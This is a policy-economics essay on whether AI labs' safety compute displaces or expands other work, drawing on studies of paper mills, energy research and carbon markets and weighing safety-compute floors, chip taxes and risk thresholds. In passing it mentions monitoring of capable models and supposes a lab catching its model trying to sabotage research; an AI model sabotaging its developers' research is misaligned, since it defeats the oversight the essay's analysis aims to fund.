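Neither lab has said whether it ordered more compute because of its safety work. The published totals don't show whether either did, because they predate the events. OpenAI's forecast of $50 billion in spending dates from May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic disclosed its $895 billion of commitments on 2 November, four weeks before it announced the delay. It may have been planning the delay by then, but most of the contracts had taken months to negotiate.

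Chen's statement is consistent with both views. Suppose OpenAI moved 7 units out of 100 from training to safety in August. If it then ordered 7 extra units for 2027, the displacement lasts about a year. If it ordered nothing extra, training stays 7 units below where it would have been. Because new chips take a long time to arrive, displacement shows up immediately, while any expansion would appear only in later orders, mixed in with everything else the lab buys.

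Nearly all the figures also come from the companies, and outsiders can't check them. Liu reports that some commenters in China suspected marketing. Others wondered whether labs might start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. OpenAI was under financial pressure at the time. Its revenue grew 18 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, which disappointed investors who compared it with Anthropic. Its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. That pressure could have given it reasons other than safety to postpone an expensive run.

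A weaker suspicion is that labs invented or exaggerated the delays. Anthropic had little to gain from doing so. Delays are bad news for investors, and it announced its own only 11 days after its shares began trading, when their value had already fallen from a peak of about $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. However, Amodei was campaigning for laws that would slow every lab, and a voluntary sacrifice makes that campaign more credible. OpenAI's disclosures are more convincing where they give specific details, such as the two-week pause and the hold on its largest run, than where they give a broad percentage.

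Anthropic's accounts for the last quarter of 2026 will cover the first weeks of the delay. They may show a smaller increase in research spending than in the third quarter, but cheaper chips or more efficient models could also cause that. Since the company doesn't disclose what it spends on safety, the accounts won't show how much of the freed compute went to safety work.

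## What other industries did when required safety spending rose

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed what they did after their models misbehaved, but not what they would have done otherwise. To estimate that, a researcher needs a comparison group that didn't face the extra safety need, such as similar labs or similar work inside one lab. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Economists have made such comparisons in other industries, mostly where companies had to spend more on controlling pollution. Their results range from almost complete displacement to none.

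### Pollution control at paper mills

Paper mills pollute air and water, and US laws passed in the early 1970s made them buy equipment to pollute less. *Environmental Regulation, Investment Timing, and Technology Choice* (Gray and Shadbegian, 1997) examined whether mills that spent more on this equipment spent less on making paper. It used yearly investment data for 116 mills, along with pollution control figures from 1979 to 1990 for just under 70 of them.

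A mill that spent $1 million more on pollution control over the period spent about $1 million less on productive investment, according to *Environmental Regulation Affects Technology Choice* (1998), NBER's summary of the study. The margin of error is wide. In the extra tables in Gray and Shadbegian's *Supplemental Materials*, the main estimate is about two and a half times its standard error. If the central figure is $1 of lost investment per dollar of pollution control spending, the data are consistent with a loss of about 20 cents to $1.80.

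Year-to-year changes alone would have given the opposite answer. Mills invested more in papermaking in the same years that they invested in pollution control, because closing a mill for renovation is expensive and managers did both jobs in one shutdown. The loss of papermaking investment appeared only in averages over the whole period.

In the 1998 version of their paper, Gray and Shadbegian concluded that pollution control displaced other spending within a mill and that companies also moved some investment to mills with lighter requirements. The estimated effect was about 1.7 times as large when they compared mills within the same company as when they compared all mills. Their later review, IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, suggests a reason for the displacement within a mill. If a company sets each plant's capital budget in advance, any money the plant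 spends on pollution control has to come out of its other projects.

High spending on pollution control and low investment could also have a common cause, such as an ageing mill that its owner no longer wanted to expand. To check this, Gray and Shadbegian predicted each mill's spending from factors such as local air quality and state enforcement. Mills with high predicted spending still invested less, but most of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

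The result also depends partly on how mills labeled their spending. When a new machine was both cleaner and more productive, the mill's staff had to decide how much of its price counted as pollution control. Suppose one mill labels $1 million of the price as pollution control and an identical mill labels it as productive investment. The first mill will appear to have given up $1 million of productive investment, although both bought the same machine. Labeling can't explain the whole result, because mills with high pollution control spending also invested less in total. But the same problem would affect any study that relied on a lab's own labels for safety compute.

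An AI lab that resets compute budgets every quarter is in much the same position as a paper mill with a fixed capital budget. The big difference is that the lab's compute grows, so it can use next year's chips for new safety work. The lab can also return chips to research when a safety project ends, while a mill can't use most pollution control equipment to make paper.

### Energy research and what it replaced

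After oil prices jumped in the 1970s, US companies did much more research on alternative energy, such as solar power and fuels made from coal. Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, studied whether this replaced other research. They compared 16 industries from 1983 to 1997, and 7 industries over a longer period that began in 1973. Industries that did little energy research kept up their own research when energy research grew elsewhere, so the growth didn't seem to draw resources away from the wider economy.

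Within companies that did energy research, however, Popp and Newell found some evidence that it displaced other research. Companies rarely publish research spending by topic, so Popp and Newell counted patents by year of application. At 31 companies active in alternative energy, each additional energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of other kinds. That is full displacement, but the estimate was statistically significant in only one of the six main versions of the calculation. The method also relied on outside predictors of each company's patenting, which they found to be weak. They found no clear displacement at 13 companies in the car industry, an even smaller sample.

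At 12 oil refiners, refining's share of patents tended to fall in years when alternative energy's share rose, with a correlation of −0.70. The correlation with pollution control patents was weaker, at −0.39. Some negative correlation is automatic because shares sum to 100%.

Popp and Newell changed their explanation between versions of the study. In 2009, they noted that the alternative energy companies patented more after their sales rose, which suggested that the companies had good projects they couldn't afford. In the published version, Popp and Newell (2012) still found fewer patents of other kinds, but attributed the fall mainly to companies choosing more profitable research rather than running out of money. High oil prices made alternative energy more attractive, so the companies moved their effort towards it.

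This makes OpenAI's shift of compute from training to safety in 2026 harder to interpret. The accident at Hugging Face made safety work more urgent and made it riskier to train the most capable models. OpenAI could therefore have cut training even if its safety teams had needed no chips. A study would have to estimate how much compute the lab would have withdrawn from training anyway, and count only the rest as displaced by safety work.

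Companies also report displacement when a rule forces the change. Popp and Newell cite a survey of Austrian firms by Roediger-Schluga (2003), done after Austria introduced new limits on volatile organic compounds, pollutants that evaporate from products such as solvents. Most of the firms had cancelled or postponed other research projects to do more environmental research. Postponing a project is a smaller loss than cancelling it, since an AI lab may run a postponed experiment a few months later on new chips.

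Skilled people were among the scarce resources in the energy studies, as they are in AI labs, unlike in the paper mills. Scientists who work on solar cells aren't working on refining, and Anthropic's engineers who moved to safety projects aren't working on other projects. But the energy companies hoped to sell the results of their research. Much safety work has no prospect of producing something to sell, so a lab has less reason to expand its budget for it.

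### A carbon price that displaced little

The best evidence against displacement comes from the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Owners of large power stations and factories must hand over a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The market covers only sites above a certain size, so two companies with similar resources can face different rules if one runs a single large plant and the other runs several small ones.

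Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this to build a comparison group. They matched 3,428 of the about 5,500 companies they identified with sites in the market to similar companies outside it, and compared how each group's patenting changed after 2005. The market raised low-carbon patents by 36.2 percent among the matched companies, or by 9.1 percent across all 5,500. Patents for other technologies rose very slightly.

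This is what the expansion view predicts, at least for research output. Calel and Dechezleprêtre measured patents, not spending, so a company might have either hired more researchers or got more from the ones it had.

The carbon market also placed only a light burden on companies. Permits averaged about €10 a tonne between 2005 and 2009, and the price was near zero for longer than it was near its peak of about €30. Companies made most of their early emissions cuts by running gas-fired power stations ahead of coal-fired ones, which required no research. The market accounted for only about 2 percent of the surge in low-carbon patenting after 2005. A rule that requires so little additional research is unlikely to displace much other research, whatever companies' budgets look like.

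The same could be true of a small increase in safety compute. For a lab that needs far more monitoring, the mills may be the better comparison, because they had to spend heavily on pollution control.

### Whether budgets inside a company are really limited

Displacement is somewhat puzzling in a company with plenty of money, because under the buyer's rule a new expense in one department shouldn't affect the others.

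*Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) used the 1986 collapse in oil prices to test whether a fall in income from one part of a company reduces investment in the other parts. Several large oil companies also owned unrelated businesses, and they cut investment in those businesses significantly compared with the industry median. If each business had been funded on its own prospects, it should have invested about as much as others in its industry. The cuts fell mostly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

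The sample was 39 non-oil units at 26 companies, and the average cut was about 1.5 percent of a unit's sales, according to Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*. Schnure, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, doubted that the companies were short of money. If a new cash shortage had forced the cuts, a company's cash flow should have fallen by more than its total investment. Only 12 of the 26 companies fitted that pattern:

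| What changed between 1985 and 1986 | Companies | Could a new cash shortage explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow rose, but investment fell | 6 | no |
| Cash flow fell, but investment rose | 1 | no |
| Investment fell by more than cash flow | 7 | no |
| Investment fell by less than cash flow | 12 | possibly |

Most of those 12 also behaved as if they had cash to spare. Across the whole sample, holdings of cash and securities rose by more than a quarter to $31.5 billion, and more than half the companies bought back their own shares. Schnure found only two companies that seemed short of money, and both had probably been short in 1985 too.

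Schnure makes a good case that most of these companies could have paid for the investment they cut, but that doesn't explain why their non-oil units cut investment more than similar businesses did. Managers may have cut every department's budget whether or not the company had the money.

Similarly, Shin and Stulz found that the smallest division of a diversified company invests more when the other divisions bring in more cash. They found no evidence that companies give more money to divisions in industries with better opportunities. They attribute this to "bureaucratic rigidity", meaning that each division's share of the budget tends to stay the same.

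If AI labs behave like this, they don't follow the equal-value rule closely. A safety team would gain compute as the lab grew, but would meet resistance if it suddenly needed more, even at a rich lab. The refusals OpenAI's Superalignment team met are consistent with this. Safety teams also resemble the subsidised units in Lamont's study, because other departments earn the money that pays for them. They may therefore be among the first to lose resources if a lab's revenue or funding falls.

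So far, labs have had the opposite of the 1986 shock, with rising revenue and investors willing to supply billions more. But unlike an oil company's drilling and chemicals units, which use different equipment, a lab's teams share chips, so a lab with plenty of cash may still have to take compute from one team to give it to another.

### What a study of AI labs would need

Comparing labs would probably not work. There are only about five leading labs, and they grow at very different speeds. Suppose labs typically triple their compute in a year, with two thirds of them growing between 1.8-fold and 5-fold. If one group has to raise safety from 5 to 10 percent of its compute and gets no extra chips, its other uses get about 5 percent less compute than they otherwise would. A study comparing the groups after a year would need about 1,300 labs in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that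 gap. The requirement would also affect the comparison labs, since a lab that buys more chips for safety leaves fewer for its rivals.

Comparing work inside one lab is more promising. OpenAI's monitoring system started with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher with access to OpenAI's records could therefore compare how much work its staff ran on models just above and just below that capability threshold, before and after monitoring began. If the price elasticity is 0.5, the 20 percent overhead should reduce the monitored work by about 9 percent.

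Staff might avoid the cost by moving jobs to a model just below the threshold. Each moved job would lower one group's total and raise the other's, so the gap between the groups would exaggerate the loss. Studies of pollution rules face the same problem. *The impact of environmental regulation on output* describes an analysis of pulp and paper companies from 1967 to 2012 that looks at both each company's total production and how it was divided among plants, to distinguish shifts between plants from real declines. A lab could similarly record total compute as well as compute for each kind of work.

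That design can detect displacement but not expansion, because a lab orders chips for everything at once. To measure expansion, a researcher would need the lab's purchasing plans from before the safety need arose. If the lab had planned in advance to have 100 units of compute by March, then found in July of the previous year that it needed 5 more for monitoring, its later orders would show whether it had raised the total. Customer demand would also change the plan, so the lab would have to record the reason for each revision when it made it. The records would have to cover at least 18 months because labs order so far ahead. As with the mills, a shorter study might capture the timing of the spending but miss its effect.

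The researcher would also have to define safety compute in advance. *Environmental policy and innovation* (Popp, 2019) describes a test by Bruns and Kalthaus of how much such choices matter. They took the search methods from 51 papers and produced 306 different counts of solar power patents, the largest 243 times the smallest. When they repeated two published studies with each count, the effects kept the same direction but varied in size. A study of a lab should therefore report its results under both a narrow and a broad definition, and someone outside the lab should classify the borderline projects.

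A lab could get a clearer answer from an experiment. If it plans to require every research group to run additional safety tests on its models, it could phase in the requirement over a year, choosing at random which groups go first. It could record whether those groups cut their other experiments, ask for more compute or finish later, and compare them with the groups still waiting. If the early groups got more compute, the lab would also have to check whether it had ordered new chips or taken them from the waiting groups.

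## What a required minimum share for safety would do

Several proposals would require labs to spend a minimum share, or floor, on safety. They differ in the size of the share and in what it is a share of.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They asked for a share of money, not compute, and included work that a lab might not count as safety, such as reducing bias in models and defending society against AI-enabled attacks.

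In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed requiring labs to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. In its example, labs would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. The safety minimum would start near 5 percent and rise once it seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

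California State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report it publicly and let outsiders verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

The main proposals in Washington concern audits and controls. Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and board oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and sets no share of compute for safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves room for later laws, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed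 accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) would introduce audits, emergency shutdowns or a ban on superintelligence.

At Anthropic, requiring a third of research spending to go to safety would be nearly the same as requiring a quarter of all compute. Research and development takes about two thirds of the company's compute, and a third of that is 22 percent of the total. Safety research now takes around 4 percent, so either minimum would multiply its share five or six times. A 5 percent minimum would add only one percentage point.

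It still matters whether the minimum is a share of research compute or of total compute. If it is a share of research compute, a lab can meet it without taking compute from customers, and can lower the requirement by reclassifying research as product development. Total compute is harder to understate, although a lab could try to run some work through another company.

### What the floors would leave for research

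The lab with 100 units of compute uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Floors of 70 and 25 percent would leave 5 percent for capability research, so the lab would need 1,000 units in total to restore that research to 50 units. If its compute doubled every six months, that would take about 20 months.

| Use | Before the rule | When the rule starts | 20 months later | 20 months later with no rule |
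|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Safety | 5 | 25 | 250 | 50 |
| Customers | 45 | 70 | 700 | 450 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that, without the required minimum, the lab would have kept its old shares and bought just as many chips. On that assumption, research has a tenth of the compute it would have had, even after it has recovered its original amount.

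A tenfold cut in a lab's research compute would lengthen takeoff by much less than tenfold. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a lab with a tenth of its former research compute works at 32 percent of its former speed. Under Gan's formula for growing compute, a takeoff period that would have lasted 18 months lasts about 33. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on research would, which shortens the period to about 28 months.

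The customer floor depends on demand for the service. In the example, customers' use grows almost 16-fold in 20 months, from 45 units to 700. Anthropic's spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold in the year to mid-2026, which would be only fourfold over 20 months. That figure understates demand, because customers were waiting for capacity. OpenAI's compute for uses other than research grew about ninefold during 2025, and growth at that pace would be more than enough.

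If customers wanted only 350 units, the lab's total could be no more than 500 units, and research would get 25. Under these minimum shares, research cannot exceed one fourteenth of what customers use. A lab that wanted more compute for research would have to increase customer use by cutting its prices or giving service away.

The 70 percent floor also reduces compute for capability research and increases it for customers, whether or not Gan's funding threshold would favour that for a given lab.

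### Why a share rewards buying more compute

Under the two floors, a lab that wants one more hour of research compute has to buy 20 hours: 1 for research, 5 for safety and 14 for customers. At $2 an hour, that costs $40, less whatever the customers pay. The figures below are simple arithmetic and assume the safety work earns nothing.

| What the last hours sold to customers earn | Net cost of one more research hour |
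|---|---|
| $0 | $40 |
| $1 | $26 |
| $2 | $12 |
| $2.86 | nothing |

Without the rule, the lab would stop adding customer compute once the last hour earned about $2. With the rule, a lab that valued another research hour at $26 would keep adding customer compute until the last hour earned only $1. It would accept a loss on those extra hours in order to be allowed more research.

So a share rule gives a lab a reason to buy chips that it wouldn't buy for customers alone. But if customers only just cover their costs, research costs at least $12 an hour under the rule instead of $2, and the lab will want less of it. Total compute could end up higher or lower than without the rule, as in the earlier table of price elasticities.

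Unlike a required share for safety, a fixed cap on capability research wouldn't reward a lab for buying more compute. If the regulator allowed only 5 units of capability research, a lab at that limit couldn't do more of it by adding compute, so it would buy only what customers and safety work justified. A fixed minimum of 25 units for safety wouldn't reward growth either, because the lab would meet it once and then buy further chips at the ordinary price.

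Someone has to choose a fixed amount and keep changing it, because better chips and methods let a lab do more each year with the same 5 units. A fixed safety minimum of 25 units would also be generous for a lab with 100 units and trivial for one with 1,000. A percentage needs less revision, and a regulator can apply the same one to labs of different sizes.

Growth weakens the slowdown that a percentage causes. In Gan's formula, the lab under the two floors starts the takeoff period at 32 percent of its full-speed pace. By the last and most dangerous stage, it works at about 76 percent of the pace it would have had there, because it arrives later, with many more chips. The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of its own proposal: most of the extra time comes early, while the models are weaker, and the group would prefer it late, when the risk is greater and the models can help with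 safety research. It proposes that the government measure capabilities and adjust the floors, so the percentages would need revision after all.

A lab that expands under the rule also gains compute it could switch to research when the rule ends. A lab with 1,000 units of compute, 50 of them used for research, could raise research to 500 on the day the rule lapsed, and its research would run about three times as fast. The AI Futures Project raises this danger mainly for international agreements, which might hold compute back for years. It thinks a domestic rule would not last long anyway.

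The Affordable Care Act has a rule of the same kind, requiring American health insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical claims. Suppose the minimum is 80 percent, and an insurer pays $75 in claims for every $100 of premiums. It can comply by cutting the premium to $93.75 or raising claims to $80. *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2017) found that claims costs rose nearly one for one with an insurer's distance below the minimum, by 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market. Premiums didn't change, though lawmakers had hoped they would fall.

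The study's published version, *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019), explains that the rule capped insurers' profit margins but not their profits, which gave them a reason to let costs rise. A lab could likewise meet a safety floor with wasteful work, such as running the same evaluations repeatedly. It would have less reason to do so than an insurer, because it could use the same chip-hours for useful safety work. Still, a rule that counts chip-hours doesn't reward useful work more than wasteful work.

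### Relabelling

A lab could also comply by relabelling existing work as safety work. Tax authorities have faced the same problem. A Chinese programme cut the corporate tax rate to 15 percent, initially from 33 percent, for companies that spent more than a set share of revenue on research and development. The threshold was 5 percent until 2008, and then 3, 4 or 6 percent depending on company size.

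Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax returns. Many companies reported research spending just above the threshold, and their other administrative expenses dropped sharply there. Chinese accounts record research as a type of administrative expense, so companies could easily relabel other expenses as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research.

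The rest was real, so the programme did raise research spending. If a quarter of a lab's reported safety compute were relabelled, a 25 percent floor would still put about 19 percent of its compute into safety work, several times Anthropic's present share. A floor can therefore raise safety compute substantially even if labs cheat as much as these companies did.

Labs might relabel more than that, because an auditor can tell an office rent bill from a laboratory bill, but much AI work is both safety and capability work. They might also relabel less, because closer auditing would be possible. The Chinese programme made every applicant pass a special audit, and Chen and colleagues argue that concentrating audits on fewer companies makes relabelling harder. A floor for AI labs would cover perhaps five or ten companies, so an auditor could have people inside each of them.

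A lab could also get around the customer floor by selling compute to an outside company that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. It would rely on auditors with the same access as a privileged employee, and on whistleblowers and harsh penalties where no auditors were available.

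### Publishing the work or giving the compute away

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could ever separate safety research from capability research well, because the labs know more than the regulator and much research is a mix of both. It would instead have auditors check that labs publish the results and code for everything they run on the safety compute, except for approved omissions such as code that reveals a model's design. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

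Requiring a lab to publish its code could make the research less useful. The lab may keep its best models and methods out of the experiments, and safety teams would then be studying something unlike the models the lab runs. The group's compromise lets researchers ask auditors to approve further omissions case by case, but tells auditors that any capability progress must be published. The group also considers a floor without required publication a competitive option. Under that option, auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the lab would gain by using any capability insights in its best models, and those gains would determine the floor.

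Publication suits experiments better than monitoring, because logs from watching an AI agent may contain a company's unreleased code and plans, which a lab could hardly publish. If monitoring didn't count towards the minimum safety share, a lab under the 70 and 25 percent rules would have to run it on the same 5 percent that it used for capability research. At OpenAI's overhead of 20 percent, monitoring would take up a noticeable part of that 5 percent, so the lab would have a reason to monitor less. Any workable rule would have to treat monitoring separately.

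Starting low limits the damage from mistakes. The group chose 5 percent because the result would be acceptable even if labs spent the whole share on capability research. In the example, that would raise capability research from 50 units to 55 and speed it up by about 5 percent.

Labs could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety non-profits, which have less reason than a lab to disguise capability work as safety work. Chip shortages are also most common among outside researchers. But the donations would be far larger than these groups' budgets. A quarter of Anthropic's compute bill in the second quarter of 2026 was about $107 million a week, while the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known groups, totaled about $20 million in late 2025. Outside groups would need years to find enough people and projects, unless AI agents did most of the research,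 and much of the work would still require access to a lab's unreleased models.

A lab's own safety teams would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Bengio and colleagues noted that developers can't solve the open problems in safety just by training bigger models with more computing power, and that some may need breakthroughs. Raising the required share slowly from 5 percent gives teams time to hire and to learn which work benefits from more chips.

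### Rivals outside the rule

A required minimum share for safety puts a lab at a disadvantage only if its rivals don't have one. Stanford economist Charles Jones describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma in an account by the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). Each lab reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it should race too. A minimum that applied to every lab would slow them all, so none would fall behind by being careful. That is the best argument for a legal requirement over voluntary pledges.

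The argument doesn't extend to foreign labs if the rule is domestic. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at about four to eight months in raw capability. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, which is less than the 15-month delay in the example. Labs that only slowed down would be harder to overtake, but the full minimum shares would use up much of the lead.

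The group replies that a slower American frontier leaves Chinese companies less to copy or steal, and that the US could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead. China might also adopt similar rules for its own safety. Speeding up would be easy in one respect, since the chips would already be there. But a government might not notice in time that its lead was at risk, because outsiders can't see a foreign lab's best internal models.

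Some of the displaced work could also move to other companies. If regulated labs trained less, researchers and investors might move to firms too small for the rule to cover. If the labs instead expanded their compute to restore the displaced research, they would raise chip prices for everyone, including safety researchers elsewhere. A rule that covered a company's compute wherever its data centres were would at least stop labs from avoiding it by building abroad.

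### A tax on chips instead

Another possible way to fund safety research is a tax on GPUs, the main type of AI chip, which Jones (2025) raises as a question at the end of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones calculates that Americans' usual willingness to pay for safety implies spending about $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the model's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified, even with no weight on future generations.

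A tax and a floor have nearly the same effect on a lab's other work. If safety work earns nothing, a 25 percent floor makes other compute as expensive as a 33 percent tax would. The two policies differ in who does the safety work. With a tax, the government decides which research to fund, so nobody has to judge whether a lab's own projects count as safety work. But the researchers it funds may have no access to the models that matter most.

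The economist Brian Albrecht opposes any tax on compute in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He argues that compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else, and that taxing inputs shrinks the whole economy. A narrow definition of taxable compute would be easy to avoid by relabelling, while a broad one would tax every device with a processor. Data centres can also move to Canada or the Gulf states, and the tax would raise little revenue compared with GDP.

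Albrecht was writing about taxes meant to slow automation or pay for redistribution, and the last objection is weaker when the money is for safety research. A 1 percent tax on the industry's $700 billion a year of data centre spending would raise $7 billion, nearly eight times the annual cost of the compute used for Anthropic's safety research. That is far short of Jones's figure of 1 percent of US GDP, which is roughly $300 billion. The objections about definitions and moving abroad still apply fully, and they become more serious as the rate rises.

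A tax on compute would affect total demand much as a required minimum share does. With a price elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent tax cuts the labs' compute by about 0.5 percent. If safety researchers spent the proceeds on chips, they could buy about 1 percent of the labs' original compute, so about half of what they bought would add to total demand and half would replace compute the labs had given up. The higher price might also slow progress on performance more than progress on safety, as it can in the race model of Jensen and colleagues.

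### Moving compute only when the risk is high

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published a narrower proposal in August 2026. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, to write guidelines for a period of very fast AI progress. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI that automates AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would consider moving compute and researchers from the risky work to safety, defences against misuse, and serving customers. The guidelines would also include ways to keep the companies commercially viable during the shift. IFP says nothing yet justifies such a step, and it doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines in advance.

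IFP wants any policy to meet five conditions, and a permanent floor does badly on several of them. IFP says a policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, but floors of 70 and 25 percent would leave less compute for all capability research, including work on models for medicine. A policy should also do little harm if the risks turn out to be small, which is plausible for a floor of 5 percent but clearly not for one of 25. Finally, it should not put cautious countries at a disadvantage, and IFP warns that domestic enforcement alone may put American companies behind Chinese ones.

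Floors do better on the remaining two conditions. The customer floor would speed up the spread of existing AI, as IFP wants. A percentage is also hard for a government to misuse because it applies to every lab alike. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal rule would limit each company's monthly risk, but admits that such a limit depends on assessors' judgement. A hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule checked against compute records.

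A floor also doesn't adjust to particular dangers. If a lab catches its model trying to sabotage research, it most needs to stop using that model, and a required minimum share gives it no extra reason to do so. A limit on risk would give it one, and IFP's thresholds could too if the guidelines covered such cases.

Waiting for a threshold would mean having to move compute quickly when nobody had done it before. In August 2026, OpenAI's models had to wait while engineers moved them to secure environments, and safety teams can't absorb a fivefold increase in a week. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments and companies to try out a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now, mainly to work out the publication rules. At Anthropic's mid-2026 spending, going from 4 to 5 percent would cost about $4 million a week, if its existing safety research met the rules.
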